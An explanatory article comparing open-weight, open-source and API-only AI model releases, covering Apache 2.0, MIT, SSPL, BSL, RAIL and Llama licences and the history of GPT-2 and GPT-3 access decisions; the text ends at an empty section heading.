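# Open-weight, open-source and API-only AI models: licences and what "open source" means

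## What a model release contains and what Apache 2.0 grants

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer adjusts the weights as it processes large amounts of text, images or other data. The company that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet, or it can put them on a public website where anyone may copy them. A company that publishes weights usually attaches a licence, which sets out what other people may do with them.

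"Open source" has had a fairly settled meaning in software since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit body, set out the ten criteria it uses to judge software licences. Companies now also use the term for AI models whose weights anyone can download, although the licence terms would sometimes fail those criteria and the release usually lacks what an outsider would need to rebuild the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the label often overstates how much a developer has disclosed, and they prefer the narrower term "open-weight".

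### The parts of a model

Katie Steen-James divides a model into training data, weights and code in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Splitting the code further is useful because its parts do different jobs.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Someone who has them can check what they contain, including any private or copyrighted material, and can trace a behaviour of the model back to its cause. Steen-James describes how researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had published the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved part-way through training.

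Training code is the software that filters the data, sets up the model and runs the training. It shows the method, which a reader can try on other data, but nobody can use it to reproduce the original model without the original data.

The weights are the numbers that training produces. Inference code is the software that loads the weights and computes answers from them, following the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers connect. With the weights and this code, a person can run the model on their own machine. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data so that it does a particular job better. They cannot tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on, or say with any confidence why it gives a certain answer.

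*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) has a much longer list of 17 parts, which also covers evaluation results, documentation and the code that cleans the data. It sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation; the middle one adds the code for training, running and testing the model; the highest adds the datasets and the intermediate checkpoints. Most usefully, it separates completeness (which parts the developer published) from openness (whether the licence on each part leaves people free to use it). A release can do well on one and badly on the other. The research collaboration BigScience published weights, data and code for its language model BLOOM, but restricted their use, so White and colleagues do not call it open. They accept GPT-J, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as open because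 its licence has no such restrictions.

Even with a complete release, most people could not afford to retrain the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. For the largest models, outsiders probably benefit from the released data and code mainly by inspecting them, which costs far less.

### Four forms of release

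A company that keeps its weights private can still sell use of the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's servers and get text back. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models closed to all outsiders to models with everything published. Most of the options for a user choosing what to build on take one of four forms: API-only models, weights under the company's own custom licence, weights under a permissive licence (a standard open-source licence with few conditions), and weights together with training code and data. The last column of the table assumes that all the parts have open licences.

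| Can a user… | API-only | Weights, custom licence | Weights, permissive licence | Weights with code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run it offline? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| keep a version for good? | No | Yes, within the licence's terms | Yes | Yes |
| fine-tune it? | Only if the maker sells that service | Usually, within the licence's terms | Yes | Yes |
| resell access to it? | Only if the maker agrees | Depends on the licence | Yes | Yes |
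| inspect how the maker trained it? | No | No | No | Yes |
| retrain it from the start? | No | No | No | Yes, with enough hardware |

API-only models differ most from the rest in the second row. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out, a company that hosts its model can watch how people use it, limit or cut off a customer, change the safeguards and discontinue the model. It loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. This is the chief safety argument against publishing the most capable models, since a malicious user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the weights. But many customers want a copy that the developer cannot control, because they can keep confidential data in-house and nobody can retire the version on which they built their product.

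The terms in the second column depend on what the company chose to write. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, who presented a study of licences in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), pointed out that some custom licences link to a use policy on another web page, so the company can later change the terms without changing the licence file.

Some models are released without a licence. Toscano searched Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, for the tags "open" and "open source" and examined about 20,000 models. Nearly 60% had no licence. The figure is rough because, as Toscano says, the search also returned models that did not belong. People who download a model without a licence have no recorded permission to use it.

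*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a current example of the fullest form of release. In October 2026, the project behind this family of models released the weights and the training and evaluation code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and every dataset it used is public. However, anyone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable-use policy.

Writers do not agree on names for these forms. A table in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models as "open weights" but puts OpenAI's gpt-oss in a lower category, "partially open", although OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights under Apache 2.0. The *International AI Safety Report* counts gpt-oss as open-weight, like the others. Asking what a user can do with a release avoids some of this confusion.

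### The four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

The idea that users should have rights over the software they run is older than the phrase "open source". The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for those rights, calls a program free software if users are free to run it for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on their changed versions. These four freedoms are numbered 0 to 3 because, as *What is Free Software?* explains, the foundation listed only three around 1990. It later added the freedom to run the program as number 0 to avoid renumbering the others. "Free" refers to these freedoms, not to price. People may sell free software, and a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

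Writers on AI usually shorten the list to use, study, modify and share, the wording in the OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI. Studying and changing a program depend on its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, as opposed to the compiled form that a computer runs. The foundation defines source code as the preferred form of the program for making changes.

The OSI's own test for licences, the Open Source Definition, grew out of the guidelines of Debian, a project that distributes free software. In outline, its ten criteria are these:

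1. Free redistribution: anyone may sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection, and the licensor may not charge a royalty for that.
2. Source code: the program must come with its source code, or with an easy way to get it, in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it.
3. Derived works: people may modify the software and distribute the result under the same terms.
4. Integrity of the author's source code: a licensor may ask that modified versions carry a different name, or that changes travel as separate patches, so long as people may distribute programs built from the modified code.
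5. No discrimination against persons or groups.
6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour.
7. Distribution of the licence: the rights pass to every recipient, with no further agreement to sign.
8. No tie to a product: the rights survive when someone takes the program out of the collection it came in.
9. No restriction on other software that happens to travel with it.
10. Technological neutrality: no term may depend on a particular technology, which rules out a licence that takes effect only when the user clicks a button.

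Criteria 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition cause most of the trouble for AI companies. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reasons for both. Criterion 5 bans discrimination against persons because a project gains from having the widest range of contributors. Under this rule, a licence may remind users that export laws exist but may not make obeying them a condition. Criterion 6 bans discrimination against fields of use, to stop licensors from excluding businesses. For example, a licence may not bar use in a business or in genetic research.

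Under the two criteria, an AI model's licence cannot be open source if it treats one group differently or closes off a field of use, however generous its other terms. A licence that requires a separate agreement from firms with more than 100 million users treats one group differently. One that allows any use of the weights except selling access to them closes off a field of use. So does one that bans using the model to build weapons or spy on citizens, even if the company means well.

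Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think this is a serious defect. They argue that powerful models need lists of forbidden uses, and propose adding one to a rewritten Apache licence, which would then no longer meet criterion 6. The Free Software Foundation takes the opposite view about software in general, saying that developers who pass a program on "are not entitled to impose" their purposes on the people who receive it. The value of a ban depends largely on whether it would stop dangerous users, and Chae and colleagues concede that developers of open-weight models often have no practical means of detecting misuse. A ban would probably constrain mostly companies with legal departments, which were not the main worry, although it would give a developer grounds to object when a known firm breaks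 it.

### Apache 2.0, clause by clause

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source programs, issued version 2.0 of its licence in January 2004 and designed it for others to reuse. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues found 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT licence, the next most common permissive licence. The foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) has nine sections, and its text is the same whoever uses it. Google, for example, reproduces it on its site for its Gemma models.

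Section 1 defines the terms. The "Work" is whatever the owner makes available under the licence, as shown by a copyright notice. "Source" form means the preferred form for making modifications, and "Object" form means anything produced by mechanically transforming the source, such as a compiled program. "You" can be a person or a "Legal Entity". A legal entity includes every company under common control with the one that uses the work, so a subsidiary and its parent count as one user.

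Under the copyright licence in Section 2, each contributor, meaning the original owner and anyone whose additions the owner accepted, gives every recipient permission to copy the work, make derivative works from it, display and perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. The permission is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". A bank may put a model's weights on its servers, a start-up may fine-tune them and sell the result, and a cloud company may charge customers for the model's answers. The section sets no conditions on the user's size, income, country or purpose.

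Someone with the right to copy software could still infringe a patent on a method it uses, so Section 3 of Apache 2.0 grants patent permission too. Each contributor permits others to use, make and sell the work under the contributor's own patents, but only those that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work to which it was added. This does not protect users against patent holders who never contributed.

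A licensee loses this patent permission if it files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent. Suppose company A releases a model under Apache 2.0 and holds a patent on a technique in it. Company B downloads the model and gets A's permission to use the technique. If B then sues company C, alleging that the model infringes one of B's own patents, B loses A's patent permission on the day it files. A counterclaim by B would have the same effect, as would a suit by B's parent company, because of how the licence defines "You". B keeps its copyright permission under section 2, but A could now sue B for patent infringement if B continues to use the model. The clause gives everyone who relies on a work a reason not to sue the others over it.

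Section 4 sets the conditions on passing the work along. People who distribute copies, changed or unchanged, must do four things:

- give each recipient a copy of the licence;
- mark the files they changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in any source form they distribute;
- reproduce the attributions from the NOTICE file, a short text file of credits, if the work came with one.

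People who modify an Apache-licensed model need not publish their changes. They may license their modifications, or the derivative work as a whole, under different terms, so a company can improve the model and sell its version under a restrictive licence. "Copyleft" licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) prevent this by requiring people who distribute modified versions to do so under the same terms. The conditions in section 4 of Apache 2.0 hardly affect a business that runs the model on its own machines and sells the answers, since its customers never receive a copy.

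Section 5 puts contributions under the same licence unless the contributor states otherwise. Section 6 grants no trademark rights except to describe the work's origin, so a firm may say that its product derives from Gemma but gets no right to trade under the name.

Sections 7 and 8 shift the risk to the user. The owner provides the work "AS IS", with no warranty that it functions, suits any purpose or avoids infringing other people's rights. Contributors are not liable for damages except where the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The lack of a warranty against infringement matters more for a model than for most programs. Chae and colleagues note that people who hold rights in the training data may still bring claims, whatever the licence on the weights. Section 9 allows a distributor to sell support or a warranty on its own responsibility.

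Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, citing sections 2, 4 and 9. The reference to section 9 looks like a mistake, because they cite it for the point that users need not accept the licence, while the section concerns warranties. Their argument holds without it, since section 2 gives broad permission and the conditions in section 4 do not include a ban on certain uses. People click to accept the Apertus policy on Hugging Face, but Apache 2.0 does not oblige them to pass the policy on, so a person who gets the weights from them may never see it.

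Apache 2.0 was written for software, and some specialists doubt that it suits weights. White and colleagues regard weights as data and recommend licences written for data, such as the Linux Foundation's CDLA-Permissive-2.0. They worry that a software licence leaves unclear whether people may modify and redistribute weights, and that a developer could exploit this to demand royalties once a model is widely used. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the matter as still under debate. The risk seems small under Apache 2.0, because a developer who attached a "royalty-free, irrevocable" licence to a file of weights would have difficulty arguing in court that the licence didn't cover the file. Courts have not settled the separate question of whether copyright protects weights at all.

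### The MIT licence

The MIT licence has much the same effect as Apache 2.0 in 171 words, by the count in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). The name covers a family of similar texts that go back to releases from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The standard version, listed in the SPDX licence catalogue as *MIT License*, allows any person to "deal in the Software without restriction", including using, copying, modifying, sublicensing and selling it. The only condition is that copies include the copyright and permission notices. The licence also disclaims warranty and liability.

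Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence has no express patent licence, so a user who faced a patent claim from the developer would have to argue that permission to "use" and "sell" the software implied one. MIT also does not mention trademarks or require users to mark the files they changed. It does not describe the permission as "irrevocable", which leaves open whether the owner can withdraw it. These differences hardly matter to a hobbyist, but a large company building a product on someone else's model has reason to prefer Apache 2.0, mostly because of its patent licence.

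### Later versions and missing source

An owner who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 cannot later revoke the copyright licence for people who follow its conditions. The Free Software Foundation requires this of any free licence, saying the freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". The owner can delete the download page, but anyone who still has a copy may post it again under section 4.

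However, the permission covers only the version that the owner released. Suppose a company publishes version 3 of a model under Apache 2.0 and then offers version 4 only through its API. Users may keep running version 3, fine-tuning it and selling access to it for as long as they like, but they have no claim to the weights of version 4 or to fixes for version 3. The company has not breached Apache 2.0, which contains no promise about future work, and the foundation's rule about permanence forbids only retroactive restrictions. Because models age quickly, a permanent right to one version loses much of its value within a year or two.

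Apache 2.0 also does not require a developer to supply source code. In *Apache License v2.0*, a message to an OSI mailing list, Cowan (2008) explained that permissive licences are written on the assumption that the recipient already has the source code. He added that arbitrary binary data could be released under Apache 2.0, but it would not be open source because it would fail criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition.

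Whether a file of weights is like Cowan's blob depends on what counts as the source of a model. On one view the weights are the source, because people start from them when adapting a model and hardly anyone could afford to train it again. On the opposing view weights resemble a compiled program, because the developer produces them by running a mechanical process on data and code. The licence's definition of "Source" does not settle the question, although O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0* interprets it to include all information necessary or useful in modifying a work, which for a model would seem to include the training data. The OSI holds that the preferred form for modifying a model includes the weights, the code and detailed information about the data.

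The developer's legal position is the same on either view. Section 4 allows distribution in source or object form, and its conditions apply to those who receive the work, so it does not require the owner to publish anything more. A company can therefore release weights under Apache 2.0, keep its data and training code private, and accurately describe the licence as open source, though whether it may call the model open source is disputed.

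## Cloud hosting disputes and the first API-only models, 2018–2023

An open-source licence lets other firms make money from a program without paying its developer, so Amazon could run a free database on its own servers and charge for access. This began to hurt the developers of databases and similar software when their customers started renting the programs from large cloud firms instead of installing them. Between 2018 and 2023, several developers rewrote their licences to prevent this. Companies that publish AI model weights now have the same problem, and the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), treats MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp as precedents for the licence terms that some AI companies have since adopted.

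### MongoDB and Elastic

MongoDB published its database under the AGPL, a copyleft licence for software used over a network, until 16 October 2018, when it switched to its own Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets others use it on a server must publish the modified source code, but a cloud firm that runs the program unmodified need not publish anything. MongoDB (2018) complained that cloud vendors could "capture all of the value" of a successful project while contributing little, and said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over ten years.

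The SSPL is version 3 of the GPL with a new section 13. Anyone who offers the program to third parties as a service, modified or not, must publish the source code of the whole service under the SSPL, free of charge. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* lists what this covers, including the software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that someone else could run the same service. To offer MongoDB as a service under the SSPL, Amazon would have had to publish much of the software behind its cloud business.

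MongoDB asked the OSI to approve the licence. Reviewers on the OSI's mailing list doubted that even a willing company could comply, since parts of any hosting system belong to someone else or carry incompatible licences. They also asked whether section 13 broke criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition, which bars restrictions on other software. In November 2018 MongoDB offered a second version that exempted some standard components and let companies publish parts of the service under other open licences if they had no right to release them under the SSPL. It gave up seeking approval in March 2019. Horowitz (2019), MongoDB's technology chief, wrote in *Approval* that the SSPL met the definition but that the necessary consensus "does not currently appear to exist". The FAQ still quotes section 13 in its original wording, so the concessions apparently never reached users.

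MongoDB had a reasonable argument that every copyleft licence sets conditions on people who pass a program on, and that the SSPL extends this idea to people who host one, without forbidding hosting. The counterargument is that a condition can be heavy enough to act as a ban. *SSPL is a free license* (rqosa, 2025), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, reports that Bruce Perens, the main author of the Open Source Definition, argued that section 13 of the SSPL failed the definition's criterion 6, on fields of use, and criterion 9.

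Elastic, the second company to adopt the SSPL for a prominent product, made Perens's case easier to argue. In January 2021 it announced that the Apache-licensed code of its search engine Elasticsearch and the companion product Kibana would move to a choice between the SSPL and its own Elastic License, starting with version 7.11. In *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Elastic cited Amazon's Elasticsearch service as an example of companies profiting from the code without contributing back, and said the change "will restrict cloud service providers from offering our software as a service".

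The Open Source Initiative's board quoted that phrase in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* as an admission that Elastic meant to close off a field of use. The board accepted that a company may choose a proprietary licence when its business needs one, but it objected to Elastic presenting the result as open, a practice it called "fauxpen". It also sided with outside contributors, who had given their work to an Apache-licensed project and now found it inside a proprietary product. InfoQ (2021) quoted the programmer Drew DeVault as saying that Elasticsearch belonged to its 1,573 contributors. His claim is more moral than legal, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone release a derivative work under different terms.

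Neither licence seems to have made Amazon pay. After MongoDB's change, Amazon released a compatible service, DocumentDB, and Wikipedia's *Server Side Public License* reports that the SSPL did not appear to bring MongoDB the cloud revenue it wanted. After Elastic's change, Amazon forked both programs, taking the last Apache-licensed versions and developing them separately. Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source, again* dates the resulting OpenSearch project to April 2021.

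In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third option, so Elasticsearch again had an OSI-approved licence. Elastic denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. It said it had expected the fork, that Amazon was now fully invested in the fork, and that customers no longer confused the two products. Elastic was judging its own decision, but its account fits its choice of the AGPL, which allows cloud firms to host unmodified Elasticsearch. The company could accept that risk once its largest competitor had committed to other code.

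### HashiCorp and delayed open-source publication

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool companies use to set up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. On 10 August 2023 it announced that future releases of its products would move from the Mozilla Public License 2.0 (MPL), an open-source licence, to the Business Source License (BSL). It gave much the same reason as the others, saying that some vendors used open-source projects for their own commercial goals without "material contributions back".

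HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) lets people use the software in their business but not host it for third parties, or embed it in a product, to compete with HashiCorp's paid versions. A product competes if its maker charges for it and its capabilities overlap significantly with those of the paid versions. Internal use is always allowed.

In this dispute, the two sides agreed that the BSL is not an open-source licence. HashiCorp called it "source-available", meaning that anyone can read the code but the terms do not qualify as open source. *Adopting and Developing BSL Software*, by MariaDB, the database company that wrote the BSL, says the licence does not meet the Open Source Definition because the definition does not allow limits on particular kinds of use.

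Users mostly objected to the uncertainty. Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, reported that nearly 100 companies had signed a protest manifesto within two weeks. The signatories asked what would happen if HashiCorp's products grew to overlap with theirs, or if HashiCorp changed its mind about what "competitive" meant. Under the licence text of 17 October 2023, a product that did not compete when its maker launched it does not start to compete because HashiCorp adds features. The second concern is stronger, since the licence refers readers to a page on HashiCorp's website for binding guidance.

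Edge also explained that HashiCorp could change the licence on code that outsiders had written because it had required every contributor to sign an agreement letting it sublicense their work on any terms. The Linux kernel has no such agreement, and tens of thousands of people and companies hold copyright in it, so in practice nobody can change its licence. When all of a project's contributors have signed such an agreement with one company, that company can decide whether the project stays open.

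The protesters forked the last MPL version. In September 2023 the Linux Foundation (2023), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, took in the fork under the name OpenTofu. Both tools were still in use in June 2026, when *OpenTofu vs Terraform* (Chizhik, 2026) compared them for companies deciding whether to switch. HashiCorp, which IBM has owned since February 2025, has kept the BSL.

Unlike the SSPL, the BSL expires. In *Delayed Open Source Publication*, Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024) use the title phrase for a company's planned practice of releasing software under a proprietary licence and later publishing the same code under an open-source one. Their earliest example is Ghostscript, which its author, L. Peter Deutsch, began to release this way around 1998. Deutsch barred commercial redistribution of each new version and put it under the GPL when it was about a year old, hoping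 that the period of exclusivity would pay for development. The later owners dropped the delay in 2006, having found that their commercial customers were paying to avoid the GPL's conditions and that the delay made little difference to this.

Ghostscript's developers had to make a second release by hand. The BSL builds the switch into the licence. SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* has a fixed text that allows anyone to copy, modify and redistribute the work and to use it outside production, for instance in testing. The licensor then fills in three terms:

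- The Additional Use Grant says which production uses are allowed as well, if any. The first BSL release, MariaDB's MaxScale 2.0 in 2016, had an equivalent term that allowed free production use with fewer than three database servers, as ScanCode LicenseDB's *Business Source License 1.0* records.
- The Change Date is the day on which the restrictions end.
- The Change License is the open-source licence that then takes over. It must be compatible with the GPL.

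Each version released under the BSL becomes open source automatically, no later than four years after its first public distribution, even if the licensor wrote a later date. The licensor cannot postpone the change for a version it has already published. Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects under the BSL. Half chose four years, and most of the others chose less. The database DragonflyDB chose five years, but under the standard text its code would become open source after four.

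HashiCorp published Terraform 1.6.0, for example, on 4 October 2023 with a four-year term and the MPL as its Change License. Spacelift, a vendor with a stake in OpenTofu, therefore expects that version to return to the MPL around 4 October 2027. Until then, a firm needs a commercial licence from HashiCorp to sell a competing hosted service based on 1.6.0. Version 1.5.7 stays under the MPL. Each version has its own four-year term, so a release from December 2026 would stay restricted until December 2030, and the newest fully open version of Terraform will always be about four years old.

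Old code also needs security fixes. *The complexity of BUSL transformation* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes what happened when MaxScale 21.06 reached its Change Date on 3 June 2024 and volunteers for Fedora, a free Linux distribution, considered including it. Some files in the published branch had later Change Dates, probably because MariaDB had kept adding fixes and each fix had reset the date. A fix that exists only in a newer version is still under the BSL. The volunteers could write their own, but a small fix might be identical to MariaDB's and raise the question of copying.

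MariaDB argues that the BSL charges only those who get real business value from the software, and that users can take over the code if the vendor abandons it. Schoen and colleagues wonder why so many companies choose it when the AGPL might serve them well enough from the start. Some licensors have shortened the wait before the code becomes open source. In November 2023 Sentry, a software company that had itself used the BSL, wrote a licence that bans competing services for two years and then becomes MIT or Apache 2.0. Even two years would be a long wait for a language model, because newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

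### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI was a research lab with no product to protect when it first held back a model, citing safety concerns. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and disinformation cheaply, so it released a much smaller version instead.

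Many researchers were unhappy. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. The EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but thought it had handled the announcement badly, because hinting at dangers without evidence has its own risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

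OpenAI then released larger versions step by step. It later told a US government agency that this "staged release" was meant to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects, and to let OpenAI check for harm after each stage. In November 2019 it published the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Others had already replicated the work by then (The Verge, 2019), so withholding the weights longer would have given little protection.

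The nine months without visible misuse suggest that the early warnings were overdrawn, but they do not settle the argument, since OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody had been able to misuse its full model during that time. The delay let researchers study the smaller versions first. Unlike delayed publication in the software sense, it had no promised end date, so OpenAI alone decided when the evidence was good enough.

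OpenAI did not plan to publish the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable model. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, at first as a free private test, and intended to sell it later. OpenAI said it chose this approach partly because commercial products would help pay for its research. VentureBeat also quoted the lab's argument that an API "feels inherently safer", since it could cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam but could not adjust access to a published model.

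The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) remarked that the lab had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. TechTalks saw signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company. Outsiders could not tell whether safety or income mattered more to OpenAI, because both were reasons to offer the model only through an API. The safety argument would hold even if OpenAI had cared only about income.

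Offering GPT-3 through an API also let OpenAI avoid the disputes that MongoDB and Elastic had with cloud firms. Amazon could fork Elasticsearch because it had the code, but nobody could host GPT-3 without getting the weights from OpenAI, so OpenAI didn't need a licence clause against competing services.

OpenAI claimed that its approach had reduced harm more than a hands-off one would have, but admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse. The claim is hard to check because OpenAI could not observe what would have happened if it had published the weights. In January 2025, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025).

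### Licences that forbid harmful uses

BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, also worried about misuse. In 2022 it published the weights anyway, under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people download, use and modify the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a licence of this kind too.

BigScience's licence, for example, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, built a website where developers can assemble such a licence from ten compulsory and fifteen optional clauses, all drawn from existing RAIL licences. People most often chose clauses that ban deceiving others, breaking the law and creating malware. They least often chose clauses about activities that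 could cause death or injury, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of imagining how a text generator could cause such harm.

RAIL licences fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, as Elastic's did, because the criterion makes no exception for well-meant bans. They also conflict with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, which McDuff and colleagues acknowledge even though they support the licences.

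Supporters of licences that restrict use think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Such licences let a developer who fears misuse publish a model with conditions, when it might otherwise choose, as OpenAI did, not to publish it. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, likewise prefers models that are highly open but whose licences do not allow unethical use.

Defenders of the definition can reply that people disagree about which uses are harmful. A ban on disparaging others, read literally, could apply to a satirist or a newspaper that uses BLOOM to help write a harsh restaurant review. The lists of banned uses also differ. Users of the website created more than 300 custom licences in 14 months, and a company that combines several models would have to check its product against each model's list. Open-source licences avoid this by leaving harmful conduct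 to criminal and civil law, which applies even to people who never read a licence. This argument is weaker where the law does not yet cover a new kind of harm.

Estimates of the take-up of RAIL licences differ. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences, counted broadly to include companies' custom licences with similar lists of restricted uses, covered 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licences. They describe RAIL adoption as growing but cite an earlier study that found a share above 20% after 18 months of growth from mid-2022. Either the studies counted differently or open-source licences have since grown faster.

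Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for RAIL. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a product contains a certain model but rarely how people use it, and small research groups have no staff to investigate. McDuff and colleagues add that developers who cannot trace violations may deliberately weaken their models in certain areas to get users to follow the licence.

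## Llama and other free downloads with restrictions, 2023–2024

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, wrote its own licences for its Llama language models. The licences forbid a list of uses, much like BigScience's, and require the largest technology companies to ask Meta's permission before using the models. Meta called the models open source. Llama soon became one of the most popular families of downloadable models, and many developers and journalists also began calling it open source.

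### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta released the first version, LLaMA, more cautiously. In February 2023 it offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial research licence. About a week later, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law to sites hosting unofficial copies. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. By then, Stanford researchers had used the weights, along with answers collected from ChatGPT, to build a small model called Alpaca.

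On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the announcement that "open source drives innovation". Fortune (2023) found this ironic because a little-noticed clause required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a licence from Meta.

Meta could offer everyone else generous terms because, as Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024, selling access to models was not its business. Unlike MongoDB, it would not lose customers to a firm that rented out its work.

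Llama 3 came out in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July, Llama 3.2 in September and Llama 4 in April 2025. Each has its own licence, and the differences matter to anyone building a product on these models. Meta has since turned to a new family of models called Muse.

### What the Llama licences allow and forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Most users can run it in a business, fine-tune it and sell the result. The restrictions are in later clauses and a separate use policy.

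The clause on large companies has hardly changed since Llama 2. It applies if the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version came out. Such a company must request a licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The count covers all of the company's products, whether or not they use Llama, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that hardware customers count too. Because the licence fixes the count at release, a start-up that passes 700 million users two years later keeps its rights to that version but would need permission for the next one.

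This affects only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's rivals. Unlike the SSPL, the Llama licence sets no special conditions on hosting, so a small cloud firm can sell access to the model. Meta's FAQ lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies that host Llama, and at least some of them presumably needed a separate agreement. If so, Meta used a threshold on user numbers to make very large cloud firms negotiate, which MongoDB had wanted to do through conditions on hosting.

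The licence also requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy bans crimes such as fraud and the exploitation of children, but it also bans many legal uses, including any use for military purposes, for the nuclear industry or to operate critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electricity company, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. The company could still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

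Llama 2's licence also banned using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. This was a serious limit because developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. Meta kept the ban in Llama 3 but replaced it in Llama 3.1 with a naming requirement. A developer who uses Llama 3.1 or a later version to generate training data, and then publishes a model trained on those data, must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, even if the new model contains none of Llama's weights.

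Products that include Llama must also "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". According to the FAQ, a mention in the first few sentences of a blog post is enough, but a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not.

With Llama 3.2, Meta began to withhold rights to its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation. The exclusion covers all of Llama 4's main models, since they are multimodal.

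Whether a company may use Llama 4 depends on where it is based, not on where the work takes place. A company based in Boston may have its developers in Berlin work on the model and may sell the resulting product to Germans. A company based in Berlin may not build the same product, but its staff may use the Boston company's. According to Meta's FAQ, an EU resident employed by a company based outside the EU may use the model for work but not for a personal project.

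The Llama licence is also easier to lose than Apache 2.0. Under Apache 2.0, a company that sues over patents in the work loses only its patent permission, but a Llama user who sues anyone for infringing the user's rights through the model or its outputs loses the whole licence. A newspaper that used Llama and then sued Meta, alleging that the model infringed its copyright, would have to stop using the model.

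*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) criticises the licence for its "explicit revocability". The phrase is a little strong, because outside such lawsuits Meta can end the licence only if the user breaches it. But the use policy is on a separate web page, so Meta may be able to change what counts as a breach.

### Llama and the Open Source Definition

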